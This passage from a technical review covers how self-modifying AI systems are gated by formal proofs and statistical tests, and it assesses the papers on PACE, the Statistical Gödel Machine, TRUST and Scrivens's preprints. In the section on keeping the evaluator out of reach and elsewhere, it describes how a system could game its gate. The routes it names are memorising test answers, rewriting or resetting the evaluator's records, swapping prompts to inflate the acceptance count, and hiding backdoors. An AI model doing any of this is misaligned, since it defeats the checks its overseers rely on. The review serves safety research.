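3. A fixed checker verifies the proof. It also confirms that the AI has not altered the specification or left gaps in the proof, since proof languages such as Lean and Dafny let authors mark a step as assumed.
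4. The system installs exactly the code that the checker approved.

Language models can already do part of this work. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025), Bursuc and colleagues collected 12,504 formal specifications and asked models to write code that provably met them. Off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus, a verifier for the Rust language, and 27% in Lean. The rate was probably higher in Dafny partly because it leaves much of the proof to an automatic solver, though the tasks also differ between languages. In *VERINA* (2025), a set of 189 programming tasks in Lean, Ye and colleagues tested stages such as specification and proof separately. With one attempt per task, the best model wrote correct and complete specifications about half the time, but fewer than 5% of its proofs succeeded. Newer models probably do better at both.

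A low success rate at finding proofs slows self-modification but doesn't make it unsafe, because the old code stays in place whenever the AI fails. Repeated attempts don't make a false approval more likely as long as the proof checker is sound, whereas each new attempt at a statistical test is another chance to pass by luck.

Repeated attempts are still risky if the specification has a loophole. A sorting routine that always returns an empty list satisfies "the output is in order", and an AI that tries enough variations may well find such a shortcut. The correct specification also requires the output to contain the same items as the input. Because models often write faulty specifications, people should write or at least review them, and the AI should not be able to change them without approval.

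The table shows what a proof gate can realistically check at present:

| Self-modification | Can a proof gate check it? |
|---|---|
| Rewriting a sorting routine or a file tool | Yes, with an exact specification |
| Giving a tool wider permissions | Yes, for rules such as "never write outside this folder" |
| Retraining a small controller | Often, for limits on its output over a bounded domain |
| Retraining a large language model | No, because the network is too large and nobody can formally define a harmful answer |
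| Changing a language model's prompt | No, because the effect depends on the model's weights |
| Replacing the gate | Yes, if the new gate provably gives the same verdicts, but not in general if it uses an equally strong new proof system |

Proofs about a language model's tools still limit what the model can do after retraining. If every payment has to go through a tool proven to enforce a daily limit, the retrained model cannot exceed that limit, whatever its new weights are, although it could still pay the full amount to the wrong person.

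## Statistical tests as gates on self-modification

Nobody can yet prove that a retrained language model or a rewritten prompt is safe, so developers who let AI agents modify themselves usually test each change. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, often by using tools. Most of these systems use a greedy gate, which scores the old and new versions on the same test problems and keeps the change if the new score is higher.

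### What a greedy gate gets wrong

A greedy gate can accept a change that scored higher only by luck. Suppose a change makes an agent neither better nor worse on average, but the two versions get different results on 10 of 40 test problems. The new version wins more than half of those 10 by luck about 38% of the time, so the gate accepts about 11 of every 30 such changes. If the new version instead wins only 40% of the disagreements on average, the change lowers the true score by five points, but the gate still accepts it 17% of the time.

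*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) measured this on small language models whose instructions another model repeatedly edited. The gate used 40 problems, and ZayxShawn checked its decisions on 120 others. When no real improvement was available, the greedy gate still accepted 13 to 21 edits per run. Between 72% and 100% of those edits brought no gain on the 120 other problems, and the most fragile model ended up 4.9 points worse.

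Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, describe one such mistake. The change was an instruction for a coding agent to finish once its program would pass the first example in the problem statement. On 40 test problems, four scores rose, two fell and 34 stayed the same. The average rose from 60.5% to 64.5%, so the greedy gate accepted the change. On 300 other problems, the average fell from 75.1% to 67.0%. A fair coin gives at least four heads in six tosses 34% of the time, so four wins against two losses was hardly evidence of improvement.

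The gate can also overfit, which happens when a system learns the test problems themselves. In a stress test, Gao and colleagues used the same 20 questions in every round, both to suggest changes and to judge them. The score on those questions rose by 24.4 points. The score on 100 unseen questions was up 5.1 points after the first round but 2.2 points below its starting value by the tenth. One accepted change stored a test question and its correct answer in the agent's memory.

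### Testing by betting

ZayxShawn's alternative, PACE, treats each test as a series of bets. It starts with a stake of 1 and uses only problems that exactly one version solves. On each of these, it bets half the current stake on the new version, so a win multiplies the stake by 1.5 and a loss halves it. The gate accepts the change if the stake reaches 20 and rejects it if the problems run out first. Eight wins in a row are enough, since 1.5⁸ is about 25.6.

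If the new version is no better than the old one, every bet is fair or unfavourable, so the average stake never rises above 1. By Ville's inequality, the stake therefore has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The tester can thus check the stake after every problem and stop as soon as it reaches 20. Checking an ordinary 5% test after every problem would give a useless change many extra chances to pass by luck.

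In one experiment, ZayxShawn planted a single large improvement among noisy proposals. PACE accepted that improvement and nothing else in all five runs, while 30% to 42% of the greedy gate's acceptances were false. When the planted improvement was smaller, worth about 18 points, PACE captured 14 of them on average and the greedy gate captured all 18.

PACE's 5% limit applies to each change separately. A system that tests 100 useless changes could accept five of them on average, so the guarantee weakens as the system keeps modifying itself. PACE also reuses its 40 problems, and ZayxShawn offers only experimental evidence that this does little harm.

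### Statistical Gödel Machines

The Statistical Gödel Machine (SGM), which replaces the Gödel machine's proof with a statistical test, limits the chance of any false acceptance over the system's whole life. In the revised version of their paper, Wu and colleagues define the utility U(s) of a version s as its average score on tasks from a fixed distribution, where each score lies between 0 and 1. The kth test compares a candidate cₖ with the current version sₖ. Its null hypothesis, which the data must refute before the gate accepts the change, is

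U(cₖ) − U(sₖ) ≤ 0

A change that makes no difference therefore counts as an error if the gate accepts it. Each test works as follows:

1. Freeze the candidate, the current version and the scoring rule.
2. Reserve a share αₖ of the total permitted error δ.
3. Draw new tasks at random, run both versions on each, and record the difference in score, X, which lies between −1 and 1.
4. After each task, multiply the stake by 1 + λX, where λ is the fraction of the stake at risk. Accept the change if the stake reaches 1/αₖ.
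5. Record the test and the share it used, even if the candidate failed.

The gate can split its initial stake between several values of λ and add up the results, because large bets confirm large gains faster but are worse than small bets at detecting small gains.

One valid choice of error shares is

αₖ = δ/[k(k + 1)]

The kth test gets δ/[k(k + 1)]. With δ = 5%, the first test gets 2.5%, the second gets 0.83%, and the thousandth gets about 0.000005%. Because 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the first n shares add up to δ × [1 − 1/(n + 1)], which stays below δ for any number of tests.

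Whatever happened in earlier tests, a non-improving candidate passes test k with probability at most αₖ, because the system fixed the candidate and αₖ before drawing the new tasks. By the union bound, the chance of at least one error is at most the sum of the individual error probabilities, whether or not the tests are independent. The chance of ever accepting a non-improving change is therefore at most α₁ + α₂ + …, which is at most δ. If the tasks and scoring rule also stay the same, then with probability at least 1 − δ the system's true average score never falls.

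### The price of a lifetime guarantee

Later tests have smaller error shares, so they need more data. Wu and colleagues give a formula for a simpler test with a fixed number of samples. A change with a true gain μ passes with probability at least 1 − β if the number of samples exceeds

(2/μ²) × (√ln(1/αₖ) + √ln(1/β))²

For a gain of 0.1 (ten points of accuracy), a total error δ of 0.05 and an 80% chance of passing (β = 0.2), the first test has α₁ = 0.025 and needs 200 × (1.921 + 1.269)², or about 2,000 samples. In the thousandth test, the first square root rises to 4.100, and the test needs about 5,800 samples. The millionth test would need only about 9,300.

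The size of the gain matters much more. Detecting a gain of one point instead of ten takes 100 times as many samples, or about 200,000 for the first test. The formula is conservative, and other tests often need fewer samples, especially when the two versions agree on most tasks.

If the number of samples can't grow, later tests rarely accept anything. With at most 512 samples of very noisy data, Wu and colleagues calculate that their betting test detects a gain of 0.1 with probability 24% at the first attempt and 4.6% at the tenth. No test with the same error share and data could detect it with probability above 14.6% at the tenth. Wu and colleagues also describe Safe Harness, a framework Cai and colleagues released in September 2026, which distinguishes this problem from a lack of good proposals, another reason a system may stop improving.

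Wu and colleagues ran controlled experiments in which they knew the true effect of every change. In one, a program adjusted a numerical integration method over 40 rounds, and the researchers repeated the run 2,000 times. A gate that compared the versions on only eight tasks made at least one false acceptance in 76.5% of runs, while SGM made none. SGM's final success rate was slightly higher (77.7% against 75.8%), but it needed 8.9 times as many evaluations. A gate that allowed a 5% error in each test also made no false acceptances and needed fewer evaluations than SGM.

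In simulations with noisier data, SGM made a false acceptance in 0.15% to 0.20% of runs, compared with 3.35% to 3.95% for the 5%-per-test gate. But nearly all of the difference came from changes that had no effect. The 5%-per-test gate accepted a harmful change in at most one run out of 2,000. When the largest available gains were 0.1, it also accepted about four times as many real improvements as SGM. The lifetime guarantee therefore prevented very little harm here, while greatly reducing the number of real improvements accepted. It would be more useful over thousands of tests, because a 5%-per-test gate would then almost certainly accept a useless change.

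Wu and colleagues also tried SGM on a network that classifies photographs. After a round of training at a lower learning rate, the new network did better than the old one on 3,941 of 25,000 random draws and worse on 954, so the gate accepted it. The next candidate gained 0.4 points on development data but did better on only 401 draws and worse on 405, so the gate rejected it. Two decisions are too few to check the error rate, and the gate that allows a 5% error rate per test would have made the same ones.

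The 25,000 draws came from a fixed pool of about 50,000 photographs. Wu and colleagues prove that drawing from the same pool again is valid as long as each draw is random and happens after the system has frozen the candidate. But the certificate covers only the average over that pool. A system that memorised the pool would validly pass the test and might be no better on new photographs.

In the revision, Wu and colleagues also no longer count several changes from the paper's earlier experiments as certified improvements, because the confidence bounds in the original graphs do not support accepting them.

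### TRUST

Gao and colleagues argue that a gate which tries to avoid every false acceptance will reject too many good changes. Their gate, TRUST, limits the expected share of bad changes among those it accepts. A change is bad if it lowers the true average score by at least a tolerated loss ε. TRUST promises that

E[bad acceptances / all acceptances] ≤ q

where the ratio counts as zero if there are no acceptances.

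The gate starts with a budget B of q. Before each test, it spends a fraction ρ of what remains. If it has already accepted R changes, the permitted error for the new test is

α = ρB(R + 1), up to a fixed maximum

and the budget falls by α/(R + 1). With q = 0.3, 30 rounds and equal spending, each round costs 0.01. The first test then has α = 0.01, and the stake must reach 100. After four acceptances, α is 0.05 and a stake of 20 is enough, though the test still costs 0.01.

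This works because each bad change makes up a smaller share of the accepted changes as more are accepted. If the gate has accepted R changes and then accepts a bad one, that change makes up at most 1/(R + 1) of all the changes it eventually accepts. A bad change passes with probability at most α, so testing one adds at most α/(R + 1) to the expected share of bad changes, which is the amount the gate counted against q for that test. These amounts add up to at most q, so the expected share is also at most q.

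A language model estimates how promising each candidate is before the test, and ρ is adjusted based on that estimate. Poor estimates can waste the budget, but the bound still holds because the gate fixes α before any results are available.

TRUST also corrects for reused test data. In the experiments, each round drew up to 40 problems from a pool of 200, so after ten rounds the system would have seen about 89% of the pool. The gate calculates the probability ζ that the next problem is one it has used before. It rescales score differences to between 0 and 1 and raises the threshold a candidate has to beat from (1 − ε)/2 to (1 − ε)/2 + ζβ.

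The proof assumes that β is large enough. Gao and colleagues set ε to 0.10 and β to 0.01, which on the original scale assumes that a change with a true loss of ten points still loses at least eight on average on reused problems. They acknowledge that they cannot determine β from data. In their stress test, the gap between the reused and unseen questions grew to 26.6 points in ten rounds, an average of 2.7 points a round. That test was harsher than the main experiments because it reused the same 20 questions every time, but the two-point allowance is still not obviously safe.

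The main experiments covered three benchmarks and two language models, with five runs of 30 rounds for each combination. The changes affected the agent's harness, meaning the instructions, memory and workflow around the model. Gao and colleagues deliberately put faults in the starting harness, such as an instruction to answer every question with the first title shown, so there was room for large improvements.

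| Gate | Accepted changes that brought no gain | Final gain in score | Largest fall during a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 45.59% | 23.6 points | 4.96 points |
| PACE | 1.11% | 22.4 points | 0.01 points |
| SGM (Hoeffding test) | 0% | 2.8 points | 0 |
| TRUST | 2.78% | 24.8 points | 0.05 points |

These averages show that a statistical gate can avoid most of the greedy gate's mistakes without giving up the gains, but they are much weaker evidence about which statistical gate is best. TRUST's 2.78% comes from two of its 30 runs, and PACE's 1.11% comes from one. SGM accepted almost nothing because it had at most 40 samples per test. By the Hoeffding formula, a candidate needed an observed gain of more than 32 points to pass the first test and 52 to pass the thirtieth.

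The table also applies a stricter standard than TRUST's guarantee. It counts every accepted change that brought no gain, while TRUST, with q = 0.30 and ε = 0.10, guarantees only that at most 30% of accepted changes lose ten points or more. On one benchmark, TRUST accepted no changes when Gao and colleagues set the tolerated loss to zero. When they raised it to 15 points, 58% of the accepted changes brought no gain.

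### Comparing the promises

| Gate | What it limits | Limit in its own main experiments |
|---|---|---|
| PACE | The chance of accepting a given change if it is not an improvement | 5% per change |
| SGM | The chance of ever accepting a change that is not an improvement | 5% over the system's life |
| TRUST | The expected share of accepted changes that lose ten points or more | 30% over 30 rounds |

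If a system has accepted 100 changes under SGM, there was at most a 5% chance that at least one of them would fail to be an improvement. TRUST's limit would allow 30 of the 100, on average, to lose ten points or more. It would also allow a 30% chance that all 100 do.

A limit on the share of bad changes gives little protection if a single bad change could do permanent damage, for example by deleting the backups. TRUST's guarantee is more useful when developers can easily restore an earlier version and mainly want the system to keep improving. Changes that lose nine points don't count as errors under this guarantee, and several in a row could do a lot of harm.

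### Bio-creep in medical algorithms

Biostatisticians know this problem from drug trials, where they call it bio-creep. If each new drug only has to be "not much worse" than the last one, a series of approvals can end with a drug much worse than the first. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studied bio-creep in diagnostic software. The US Food and Drug Administration had proposed letting manufacturers update such software under a protocol agreed in advance. The final version of the paper appeared in 2021, several years before SGM and TRUST.

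In one simulation, each update lowered either the software's sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) or its specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25. The two alternated, so every two updates lowered both by 1.25 points. A gate that allowed losses of up to five points from the latest approved version let both measures fall from about 79% to 72%. Comparing each update with every version approved so far kept both at about 78%.

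Comparing new versions only with the original doesn't solve the problem. In another simulation, the software improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. A gate that compared each version with the original kept approving versions that had lost much of the earlier improvement, because they were still better than the original.

Feng and colleagues also describe how a gate can run out of permitted error. Each test uses up some of it, and if none is restored, too little eventually remains to approve anything, a problem known as "alpha-death". They limit the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window, so that the error used by a test becomes available again once that test leaves the window. The guarantee then covers only the window. They conclude that automatic gates can't control errors indefinitely without losing much of the benefit of updating,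 and suggest that experts could carry out a full review every couple of years.

Another of their gates regains permitted error when an update proves better than the previous benchmark version. They chose not to reward every approval because a manufacturer could inflate the count by switching back and forth between two equally good versions. TRUST counts every acceptance, so a system that swapped two equivalent prompts until the gate had accepted nine swaps could lower the stake needed for its next change from 100 to 10, unless the fixed maximum on α prevented it. The expected share of bad changes would still be within the limit, but only because the swaps had increased the total number of accepted changes.

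*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that these gates control the error rate only if the data come from the same distribution throughout. Feng and colleagues simulated a case where the better of two versions kept changing. Their gate ended with software that was 63% accurate on both measures, while the original software scored 77%.

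### An average score is not a constraint on every input

Even when a gate makes no errors, it certifies only that the average score on a fixed distribution of tasks has improved. Suppose a change raises an agent's success rate from 60% to 70%, but also makes it delete a customer's files in one task out of 10,000. Scores run from 0 to 1, so the deletions can lower the average by at most 0.0001, and the true gain is at least 0.0999. Accepting the change is therefore correct by the gate's standard. Wu and colleagues state that their result does not limit catastrophic losses.

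A change can also reduce the number of constraint violations while introducing new ones. If the old version failed on 1% of inputs and the new one fails on a different 0.5%, the average has improved, but the new version fails only on inputs that the old one handled safely. A backdoor triggered by a secret phrase would not affect the score if the phrase never appears in the test tasks.

Developers can apply an error budget directly to violations by running the zero-failure test on each new version with confidence error αₖ. To certify a violation rate of at most one in 1,000 with a total error of 5%, the first version would have to pass about 3,700 random tests without a violation, and the thousandth about 16,800. With 95% confidence, every accepted version would have a violation rate of at most one in 1,000. This bound is much closer to a safety guarantee than an improvement in average score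 is, though it has the same weaknesses as any bound on a violation rate.

### Keeping the evaluator out of reach

The guarantees assume that the gate calculates the score correctly and follows its own rules. A system that can modify the gate can pass the test without improving. It could lower the pass mark, read the answers in advance, rerun a failed test and delete the record, or reset the count of past tests. Under SGM with δ = 5%, the first test is allowed a 2.5% chance of a false acceptance. If the system reset the count before every test, each test would get the same 2.5%, and the chance of accepting at least one of 100 useless changes could be as high as 92% if the tests were independent.

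Wu and colleagues therefore put the evaluator, the test data, the testing code and the record of the error budget in a protected layer that candidates can't change or bypass. They add that a restart must not reset that record, and that replacing the evaluator needs a separate justification. Passing the gate can't justify the replacement, because a higher score from a new evaluator may only mean that its scoring is more lenient.

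*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) builds a similar separation into an architecture called SEA. The language model's weights stay frozen, and the system can change only its harness and a small component that chooses between strategies. The gates run outside the agent. For coding tasks, the agent writes its own tests from the bug description and uses them to guide its search, but a hidden set of tests measures the final result. The agent can use a test it wrote only if the original, faulty code fails it.

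SEA solved four more of 52 coding tasks with one model and five more with another, each in a single run. These results don't show whether its gate on harness changes works, because Sengupta left that gate out of the coding runs to save time. Sengupta also warns that the theorems behind SEA assume that the agent does not influence the data or evaluations. When an agent generates its own training data, the conclusions may still be true, but the theorems no longer guarantee them. Protecting the evaluator prevents the agent from changing its scores, but the agent's behaviour can still change the tasks it will face.

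## Whether statistical gates must fail over many modifications

Gates with a lifetime error limit, such as the Statistical Gödel Machine, accept less and less if later tests get no more data. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, argues that gates which classify changes as safe or unsafe cannot avoid this, and that gates based on proof can. The preprint makes two demands of a gate. Let δₙ be the probability that the gate accepts the nth proposed change if that change is unsafe, and let TPRₙ, the true positive rate, be the probability that it accepts the change if it is safe. The gate must satisfy

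δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + … < ∞  and  TPR₁ + TPR₂ + TPR₃ + … = ∞

If the first sum is finite, the system has some chance of never accepting an unsafe change. If the second sum is infinite, the system never stops accepting safe changes, as long as safe proposals keep coming. Scrivens uses the second sum to measure utility, although a safe change may be useless.

### How the two sums are linked

Scrivens considers gates that accept or reject a proposed change based on some of its features, such as the size of the new weights. Scrivens assumes that any set of feature values that can occur among safe changes can also occur among unsafe ones.

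Let P⁻ be the distribution of features among unsafe changes, and let ℓ be the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a feature value is among safe changes than among unsafe ones. If the gate accepts the feature values in a set A, then δ is the integral of 1 over A under P⁻, and TPR is the integral of ℓ over A under P⁻. Hölder's inequality, a standard bound on the integral of a product, then gives for any α above 1

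TPR ≤ (∫ ℓ^α dP⁻)^(1/α) × δ^(1 − 1/α) = C·δ^β

where β = 1 − 1/α. The constant C depends on how different the two distributions are, and the argument needs it to be finite.

Suppose the feature is a single number that follows a bell curve among unsafe changes and the same curve, shifted up by one standard deviation, among safe ones. With α = 3, the bound on the gate's true positive rate is TPR ≤ 2.72 × δ^(2/3), so cutting δ by a factor of 1,000 lowers the bound by a factor of 100.

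If the gate follows a power-law schedule, δₙ = c/nᵖ with p above 1, the first sum is finite. The bound on TPRₙ then shrinks as 1/n^(pβ), so its sum is also finite if pβ is above 1, which holds when α is large enough. For example, the schedule δₙ = 0.03/n² adds up to about 0.05. With this schedule and the two bell curves, the bounds on TPRₙ add up to 0.95, so the gate would accept fewer than one safe change on average, however long the system runs.

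Scrivens acknowledges that the proof fails for schedules that shrink more slowly, such as 1/(n ln² n), and says that the best classifier may then meet both demands. For the two bell curves, it does. Its true positive rate eventually exceeds 1/n, and the sum of 1/n is infinite. The preprint also excludes several other cases:

- The features separate safe and unsafe changes perfectly.
- The parameters can take only certain separate values.
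- The system makes only a small number of changes.
- Developers restrict the changes in advance to a set that is known to be safe.

### The figures for a million changes

Scrivens calculates a ceiling on how many safe changes any schedule can accept from a fixed number of proposals. The best schedule divides the total permitted δ equally, so with a total of 1 and a million proposals, each gets one in a million. For the two bell curves, the threshold must then be 4.75 standard deviations above the average unsafe change, or 3.75 above the average safe one. About 87 safe changes in a million exceed it, so the gate accepts at most 87. The ceiling rises slowly with the number of proposals, from 33 at ten thousand to 55 at a hundred thousand and 87 at a million.

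A total of 1 is a loose limit because it lets the gate accept one unsafe change on average if every proposal is unsafe.

Scrivens compares the ceiling of 87 with 500,000 for a gate that uses proof, which assumes that the gate can prove half of the proposals safe. The 87 depends just as much on an assumption, that the separation is one standard deviation. On three simulated robots, Scrivens measured separations of only 0.059 to 0.091. At 0.091, the ceiling for a million proposals would be between one and two.

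### The ball verifier

The gate that uses proof is a Lipschitz ball verifier. It starts from weights θ₀ that someone has already verified, with a safety margin m between the system's behaviour and the limit. It also needs a sensitivity L, known as a Lipschitz constant, which is the most that the behaviour can move for each unit of change in the weights. The gate accepts new weights θ if

distance from θ to θ₀ < m/L

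A change that small moves the behaviour by less than m, so it cannot reach the limit.

If the limit in the example network is raised to 1.1, the margin is 0.1, because the network's largest output is 1. Only one of its nodes is on at a time and neither outputs more than 1, so the sensitivity to the output weights is 1. The ball therefore has a radius of 0.1, and either output weight alone may rise by less than 0.1. The gate accepts a weight of 1.09 but correctly rejects one of 1.101, because the output at (1, 0) would be 1.101. It also rejects some safe changes, such as raising both weights to 1.08, which moves them a distance of 0.113.

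Once the system reaches the edge of the ball, it cannot go any further. Scrivens therefore proposes ball chaining, which verifies the new weights and draws a new ball around them. If the example network moves to a weight of 1.05, its margin is 0.05 and the next ball has half the radius. No chain of balls can take the weight past 1.1.

### The experiments

The companion preprint *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) tested both kinds of gate. The main system was a 240-parameter neural controller that steers a simulated robot around three obstacles. Each proposed modification added random noise (standard deviation 0.01) to every parameter, and about 19% of the proposals were safe.

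Scrivens tried 18 classifier configurations, and none met the two demands. A fixed network accepted 37% of unsafe changes and 42% of safe ones, which is little better than chance. A network retrained every 50 steps soon rejected everything. Fifteen others combined five types of classifier with three sets of features. One of these, a deep network, classified its 1,000 training examples perfectly, but its false acceptance rates still added up to 52 and its true positive rates to only 66.

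These classifiers are poor gates, but the experiment hardly tests the theorem, because none of them tightened its threshold over time to keep the sum of its δ values finite. A gate with the same δ at every step fails the first requirement even if δ is one in a billion, because the sum still grows without limit.

The ball verifier did much better on the same controller. The margin, which is the robot's closest approach to an obstacle over 100 fixed pairs of start and target, was 0.326. With a sensitivity of 44.57, this gave a radius of 0.0073. The gate accepted all 500 proposals, and none was unsafe. Each check took 0.01 milliseconds, compared with 410 milliseconds for a full simulation.

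Chaining worked in some settings and stalled in others. Over ten balls, the controller's performance rose by about 10%, but in the run that Scrivens tabulates, the margin fell from 0.357 to 0.050. On a simulated robot arm, both the reward and the margin grew, which is not very surprising because the safety rule itself required a minimum reward. When Scrivens added obstacles for the arm to avoid, the margin fell from 0.046 to 0.001 and the reward stopped improving after about six balls.

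The largest test used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters. Scrivens fine-tuned it for 200 steps with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, here 1.26 million. The system accepted 158 steps without further checks because they stayed inside the ball. For each of the 42 steps that left the ball, it tested the model on ten adversarial prompts, and the model passed every time. In all, the weights moved 234 times the radius of one ball.

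### The ball is also a classifier

The ball verifier measures one feature of a proposed change, its distance from the verified weights θ₀, and accepts the change if that distance is below a threshold. Scrivens says that the bound TPR ≤ C·δ^β holds for any accept-or-reject rule, including the ball. If safe and unsafe changes overlapped on this feature, the ball could not accept any safe changes without also accepting some unsafe ones. The ball works because no unsafe change is within the threshold distance of θ₀, so the overlap assumption fails.

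Under the overlap assumption in the preprint's central comparison, a classifier with δ = 0 must have TPR = 0, while a verifier with δ = 0 can have a positive TPR. Both statements can be true only if the two gates use different features. The contrast is therefore between features that mix safe and unsafe changes and a feature proved not to mix them. A proof is a very good way to find such a feature, but the theorem does not show that classification itself must fail.

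Overlap also disappears when a gate takes all the weights as input, because a given set of weights is either safe or unsafe. At least 12 of the 18 configurations used all 240 parameters. The theorem does not apply to them, so they must have failed because the boundary is hard to learn from limited examples.

Scrivens argues that overlap is unavoidable because changes with similar features always include both safe and unsafe ones. Distance from θ₀, used as a feature, is a counterexample, since all changes that stay close enough to θ₀ are safe. The preprint cites Appendix C for the full geometric argument, but the appendix does not contain it.

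### Changes thirty times smaller

The classifiers judged changes with a standard deviation of 0.01, while the 500 changes that the ball accepted had a standard deviation of 0.00033. At a standard deviation of 0.01, a typical change to all 240 parameters has a length of about 0.155, or 21 times the ball's radius, and the ball accepted no changes at that scale. Scrivens puts its acceptance rate there below one in a million, so out of a million proposals it would accept fewer than one on average, not 500,000.

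At the smaller scale, a typical change has a length of 0.005, well inside the ball, so a gate that accepted every change would have got the same perfect result. Scrivens lists this case as an exclusion, writing that "no gate is needed at all" if changes stay within a region where all are safe.

The 500 accepted changes must also have been alternatives to the same controller rather than successive modifications. If each had been the starting point for the next, the controller would have left the ball after about three steps. We can therefore learn little from them about a system that keeps changing.

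At the original scale, the best gate in Scrivens's comparison was a shield that ran the full simulation. Over 200 proposals, its true positive rates added up to 78 and it accepted nothing unsafe. Simulating a million proposals at 410 milliseconds each would take just under five days on one machine, so a developer could check this controller that way.

### A proof with an estimated constant

The ball's guarantee is valid only if the value used for L is high enough. For the run with 500 acceptances, Scrivens estimated L by trying 300 changes to the controller and multiplying the largest sensitivity observed by 2.5. Sampling can show that L is at least a certain size, but it cannot rule out a larger value elsewhere.

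Scrivens also analytically derived values of L for controllers of the same size, obtaining 112 and 141. With L = 112 and the same margin, the radius would be 0.0029. A typical change in the run was longer than that, so the ball would have rejected practically all 500 changes. Scrivens reports that, for networks of up to 17,408 parameters, 100% of sampled changes inside balls with analytical constants were safe, but those balls are tiny, with a radius of 0.00003 at 17,408 parameters.

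In one of five runs on the robot arm with obstacles, the ball accepted six unsafe changes out of 400, though a sound verifier would never accept an unsafe change. An estimated constant may have caused these failures.

For Qwen2.5-7B, Scrivens again estimated L, this time with a safety factor of 5. Scrivens therefore calls the guarantee conditional and says the main open problem is computing a proven constant at this scale. Scrivens argues that relying on an estimate is still better than relying on a classifier with errors, because developers can improve an estimate of L but cannot get around a theorem. This argument is weaker because the theorem doesn't cover every classifier, and both gates currently depend on samples. Scrivens tested 200 random changes inside the controller's ball and found them all safe, which by the zero-failure bound supports a violation rate of at most 1.5% at 95% confidence.

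A more basic problem with the language model experiment is that its margin is too large. Scrivens calculates the radius by dividing a margin of 1.0, the share of safety prompts the model passed, by an L of 90.59. But in a second run with 50 prompts, the model's final score was 0.98, which Scrivens counts as unsafe. A perfect score was therefore at most 0.02 away from an unsafe one, and a margin of 0.02 would make the radius 50 times smaller.

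In that second run, the model failed 20 of its 49 checks. The ball accepted the other 151 steps without testing them on the prompts. Since the final model was unsafe, either the ball let an unsafe change through or the system kept a version that had failed its check. Scrivens does not say which, and concludes that the guarantee does not depend on the choice of prompts.

### Gathering more evidence

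The ceiling of 87 assumes that the gate cannot get better at telling safe changes from unsafe ones, but a gate that tests each candidate on fresh tasks can improve by running more tests. If one test separates safe and unsafe candidates by one standard deviation, the average of n independent tests separates them by √n standard deviations. With 23 tests per candidate, the formula that gave 87 gives about 517,000 accepted changes out of a million. If one test separated them by only 0.091 standard deviations, the gate would need about 2,700 tests per candidate to accept half of the safe changes.

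The number of tests has to grow as δₙ shrinks, but only in proportion to log(1/δₙ), much as in the Statistical Gödel Machine.

Scrivens extends the theorem to distributions that change over time, but only if there is a fixed limit on how different safe and unsafe changes can look, and growing tests remove that limit. Scrivens also argues that a classifier would run out of training data, since the number of labelled examples it needs by step n grows as n²ᵖ. With p = 2, it needs 100 million times as many examples by step 100 as it did at the start. But this argument applies to a gate that must learn a general rule for recognising safe changes, not to one that tests the candidate itself.

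More tests help only if the test tasks still represent what the system will face, and the system's own changes can alter what it faces. Sengupta notes that repeated retraining can still stabilize if each change shifts the data only slightly.

Testing also fails when violations are too rare to sample. With a limit of 1.1, an output weight of 1.101 makes the example network fail on about four inputs in ten million. A gate would need about 33 million random tests to reduce the chance of accepting this network to one in a million, and 3.3 billion if the weight were 1.1001. The ball verifier rejects both weights after one subtraction, using a constant that is proved for this example.

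A single statistical claim that covers every future change also avoids adding up the chances of error. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) describes a rule with two gates. One gate limits how complex the system's predictors can become. Within that limit, a single validation set can estimate every predictor's error rate to within some ε, with one overall chance of being wrong. The other gate accepts a change only if the measured error falls by at least 2ε plus a margin τ. If the estimates are all within ε, every accepted change lowers the true error by at least τ, however many changes the system tries.

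Such a gate can accept only a limited number of changes. If ε is 2 points and τ is 1 point, each accepted change must lower the measured error by 5 points, so the gate can accept at most 20. This also shows a weakness in the demand for infinitely many acceptances, because when a score has a maximum, the improvements in an endless series must eventually become negligible.

### What survives

Scrivens's theorem applies to a gate that judges every change from the same kind of limited, overlapping evidence. If such a gate reduces its false acceptances on a power-law schedule, it will eventually accept almost no safe changes. Developers who rely on a fixed benchmark of a few hundred tasks, or on a classifier that reads a few summary features, should expect this. They can collect more evidence for each change, accept a higher total risk, or prove properties of the changes they allow.

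Scrivens says that the two demands have no precedent in research on hypothesis testing or AI safety. But Feng and colleagues had already described gates that run out of permitted error and stop approving updates, and Wu and colleagues credit them with describing this problem. The ball verifier is sound wherever someone has proved its constant, though Scrivens acknowledges that it uses standard tools.

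Both preprints have a single author, and no reply or peer-reviewed version appears to have been published by October 2026. Two later papers on the same question, by Wu and colleagues and by Moser and colleagues, do not mention them in their related work sections.

### Limits on every automatic gate

Rice's theorem implies that no automatic gate can accept every improvement and nothing else. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) show how to build, for any such gate, a candidate that the gate will misjudge. Suppose the current program outputs 0, and an improvement is any program that outputs 1. A candidate could run the gate on its own code, then output 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it, so either decision would be wrong. Adding randomness doesn't help, because a deterministic gate could try every sequence of coin tosses, calculate how likely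 the randomized gate is to accept each candidate, and make the likelier decision.

A gate that requires a sound proof accepts only improvements, but Moser and colleagues show that it must miss infinitely many improvements. It can still accept infinitely many others, so it could meet both of Scrivens's demands.

The impossibility disappears if the gate scores programs under a time limit and considers a fixed number of candidates, because it can run them all. But the score may no longer measure what developers care about. Suppose an agent solves ten tasks correctly but takes two seconds on each, and the benchmark allows one second, so the agent scores 0. Each update makes it able to solve one task instantly but unable to solve another at all. After five updates, its score has risen to 5, while the number of tasks it can solve has fallen from ten to five, even though the gate measured every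 score correctly. Moser and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation from time to time with a longer limit, which would reveal the loss in this case.

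## How systems that change after approval are certified and deployed

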